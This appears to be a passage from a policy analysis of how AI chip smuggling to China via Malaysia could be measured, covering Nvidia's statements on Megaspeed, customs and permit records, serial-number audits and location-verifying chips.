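Nvidia long disputed that there was much diversion to measure. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, contrasted that remark with Huang's later testimony (EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026)).

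Nvidia was still confident about Megaspeed in the autumn of 2026. In an interview on 29 October, Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one" (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). In November, Nvidia said that investigators had "debunked" the smuggling claims a year earlier (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Megaspeed said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of violations, but the Malaysian ministry denies having cleared the company.

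Nvidia's position changed in early December. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compares two of Huang's written statements. On 1 December, Huang told two House committees that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his statement for the Senate two days later, he wrote "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", which would remain true even if investigators proved that it had. Huang also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone.

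At the Senate hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). But he maintained that Nvidia's immediate partners, including Megaspeed, were not the ones diverting the chips (Malaysiakini, *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*, 2026). Nvidia therefore no longer disputes that smuggling happens, but it has not published an estimate of the amount.

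Huang's account of the inspections is more useful for measurement than the denial. Nvidia's teams visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the visitors look inside some of them. Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). These details make it doubtful that Nvidia counted every chip, unless it later verified the contents of the boxes.

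A site visit can find no evidence of diversion even when it has occurred. Chips that have left for China are not in the building, and a sealed box looks the same whether it holds eight B200s or nothing. Inspectors need to count the chips and compare the total with the number delivered.

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up at sites in Shanghai, and accused Huang of misleading the public. A Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The letters could reveal a lot about what Nvidia knew, but they would help estimate total diversion only if they included quantities. The Shanghai reports could be more useful for measurement if someone has recorded the machines' serial numbers.

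### What Malaysia's records could add

Teoh reports that Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and that its data centres don't have to disclose who uses them. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips". Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). It could use the list to track shipments in a public registry.

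The admission is a little surprising, because every import declaration should name an importer. Malaysian customs can presumably list the companies that imported goods under the server codes, but it probably can't tell which of those servers contained controlled chips. A list from the American side would provide that information for Nvidia's own customers and, if server makers contributed, for their customers too. Malaysia could then compare the chips that arrived with those installed for every importer, as journalists did for Megaspeed.

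Researchers could check the mirror gap against permit records. If Malaysia had issued permits for 200 AI servers bound for China since July 2025, and China had recorded 3,000 expensive servers arriving from Malaysia, the difference would be hard to explain innocently. But smugglers don't apply for permits, and the papers for the shipment seized in June 2026 listed Malaysia as a transit stop to get around the restrictions. Permit records would still be useful, but mainly for showing how much of the trade is lawful.

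National totals for data-centre capacity are too coarse to reveal a shortfall of 100,000 chips. Teoh gives Malaysia's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts. If an eight-chip H100 server needs about 13 kilowatts with cooling, that is enough for around 860,000 H100s. The shortfall would be only 12% of that, and nobody knows how full the data centres are to within 12%.

### Finer product codes

A separate customs code for servers with AI accelerators would remove ordinary servers from the mirror gap. That could halve the estimate for Malaysia or leave it unchanged. China and Malaysia would have to define the code the same way for the comparison to be valid.

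Even a perfect code would not prevent false declarations. It could make them slightly more common, since customs officers would know from a dedicated code exactly which boxes to open. The new code would also apply only to future trade, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 would stay as they are.

### Audits by serial number

An auditor can detect large-scale diversion with few checks. Suppose a company has imported 136,000 chips and 50,000 of them, or 37%, are missing. If the auditor picks ten serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding all ten is 0.63<sup>10</sup>, or about 1%. If only a tenth of the chips were missing, an auditor making 30 checks would still find at least one missing chip 96% of the time.

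Measuring how many chips are missing takes more work. With 400 random checks, the auditor could estimate the missing share to within about five percentage points, or some 6,400 chips. The auditor has to choose the serial numbers, and the company must open the boxes and produce the chips quickly, before it can borrow them from another site.

Researchers could also use serial numbers to estimate the detection rate instead of guessing it. Suppose they obtained the numbers of 200 smuggled chips in China, and Nvidia or the US government compared them with shipments in known cases. If 50 matched, the detection rate would be around 25%, plus or minus about six percentage points. That would remove most of the eightfold uncertainty.

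In practice the margin of error would be wider. Chips in the same server normally come from the same shipment, so 200 chips in 25 servers are closer to 25 independent observations than to 200. The sample also would not be random, because universities and talkative dealers are easier to reach than large internet companies. It would still measure chip smuggling itself rather than tax evasion.

### Chips that report their location

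Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already verify a chip's identity and location. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, so that BIS could audit the results. EconoTimes reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors, which is probably around 1% of the world's stock of about 20 million H100e.

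Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the data centre operator installs this kind of software and can also disable or remove it. A chip that stops reporting is at least a reason to visit. If reporting became compulsory, the number of chips that failed to report would put a rough upper limit on diversion from the monitored fleet, since some of them would only be broken or switched off. That limit would hold only if operators could not fake reports.

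A signal's travel time is harder to fake. A verifier sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every 100 kilometres between the verifier and the chip adds about a millisecond to the round trip. But reply times vary even when no one is relaying the signal. If they vary by 10 milliseconds, a smuggler could leave a radio in Malaysia and relay the signal to a chip up to 1,000 kilometres away without exceeding the normal range of delays.

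Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, which keeps the operator's computers out of the exchange. In their simulations, a fast type of 5G connection reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, which could still hide a relay of about 260 kilometres. The verifier rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every reply only once the relay reached 2,000 kilometres.

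A limit of 260 kilometres would easily separate Malaysia from China, but it would be less reliable in northern Vietnam, which borders China. The results also come only from simulations of one chip on an otherwise idle network, and they leave out the check that the phone company's records match the chip's report. Existing chips don't contain the radio, so a system like this could limit uncertainty about future smuggling but could not locate the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.
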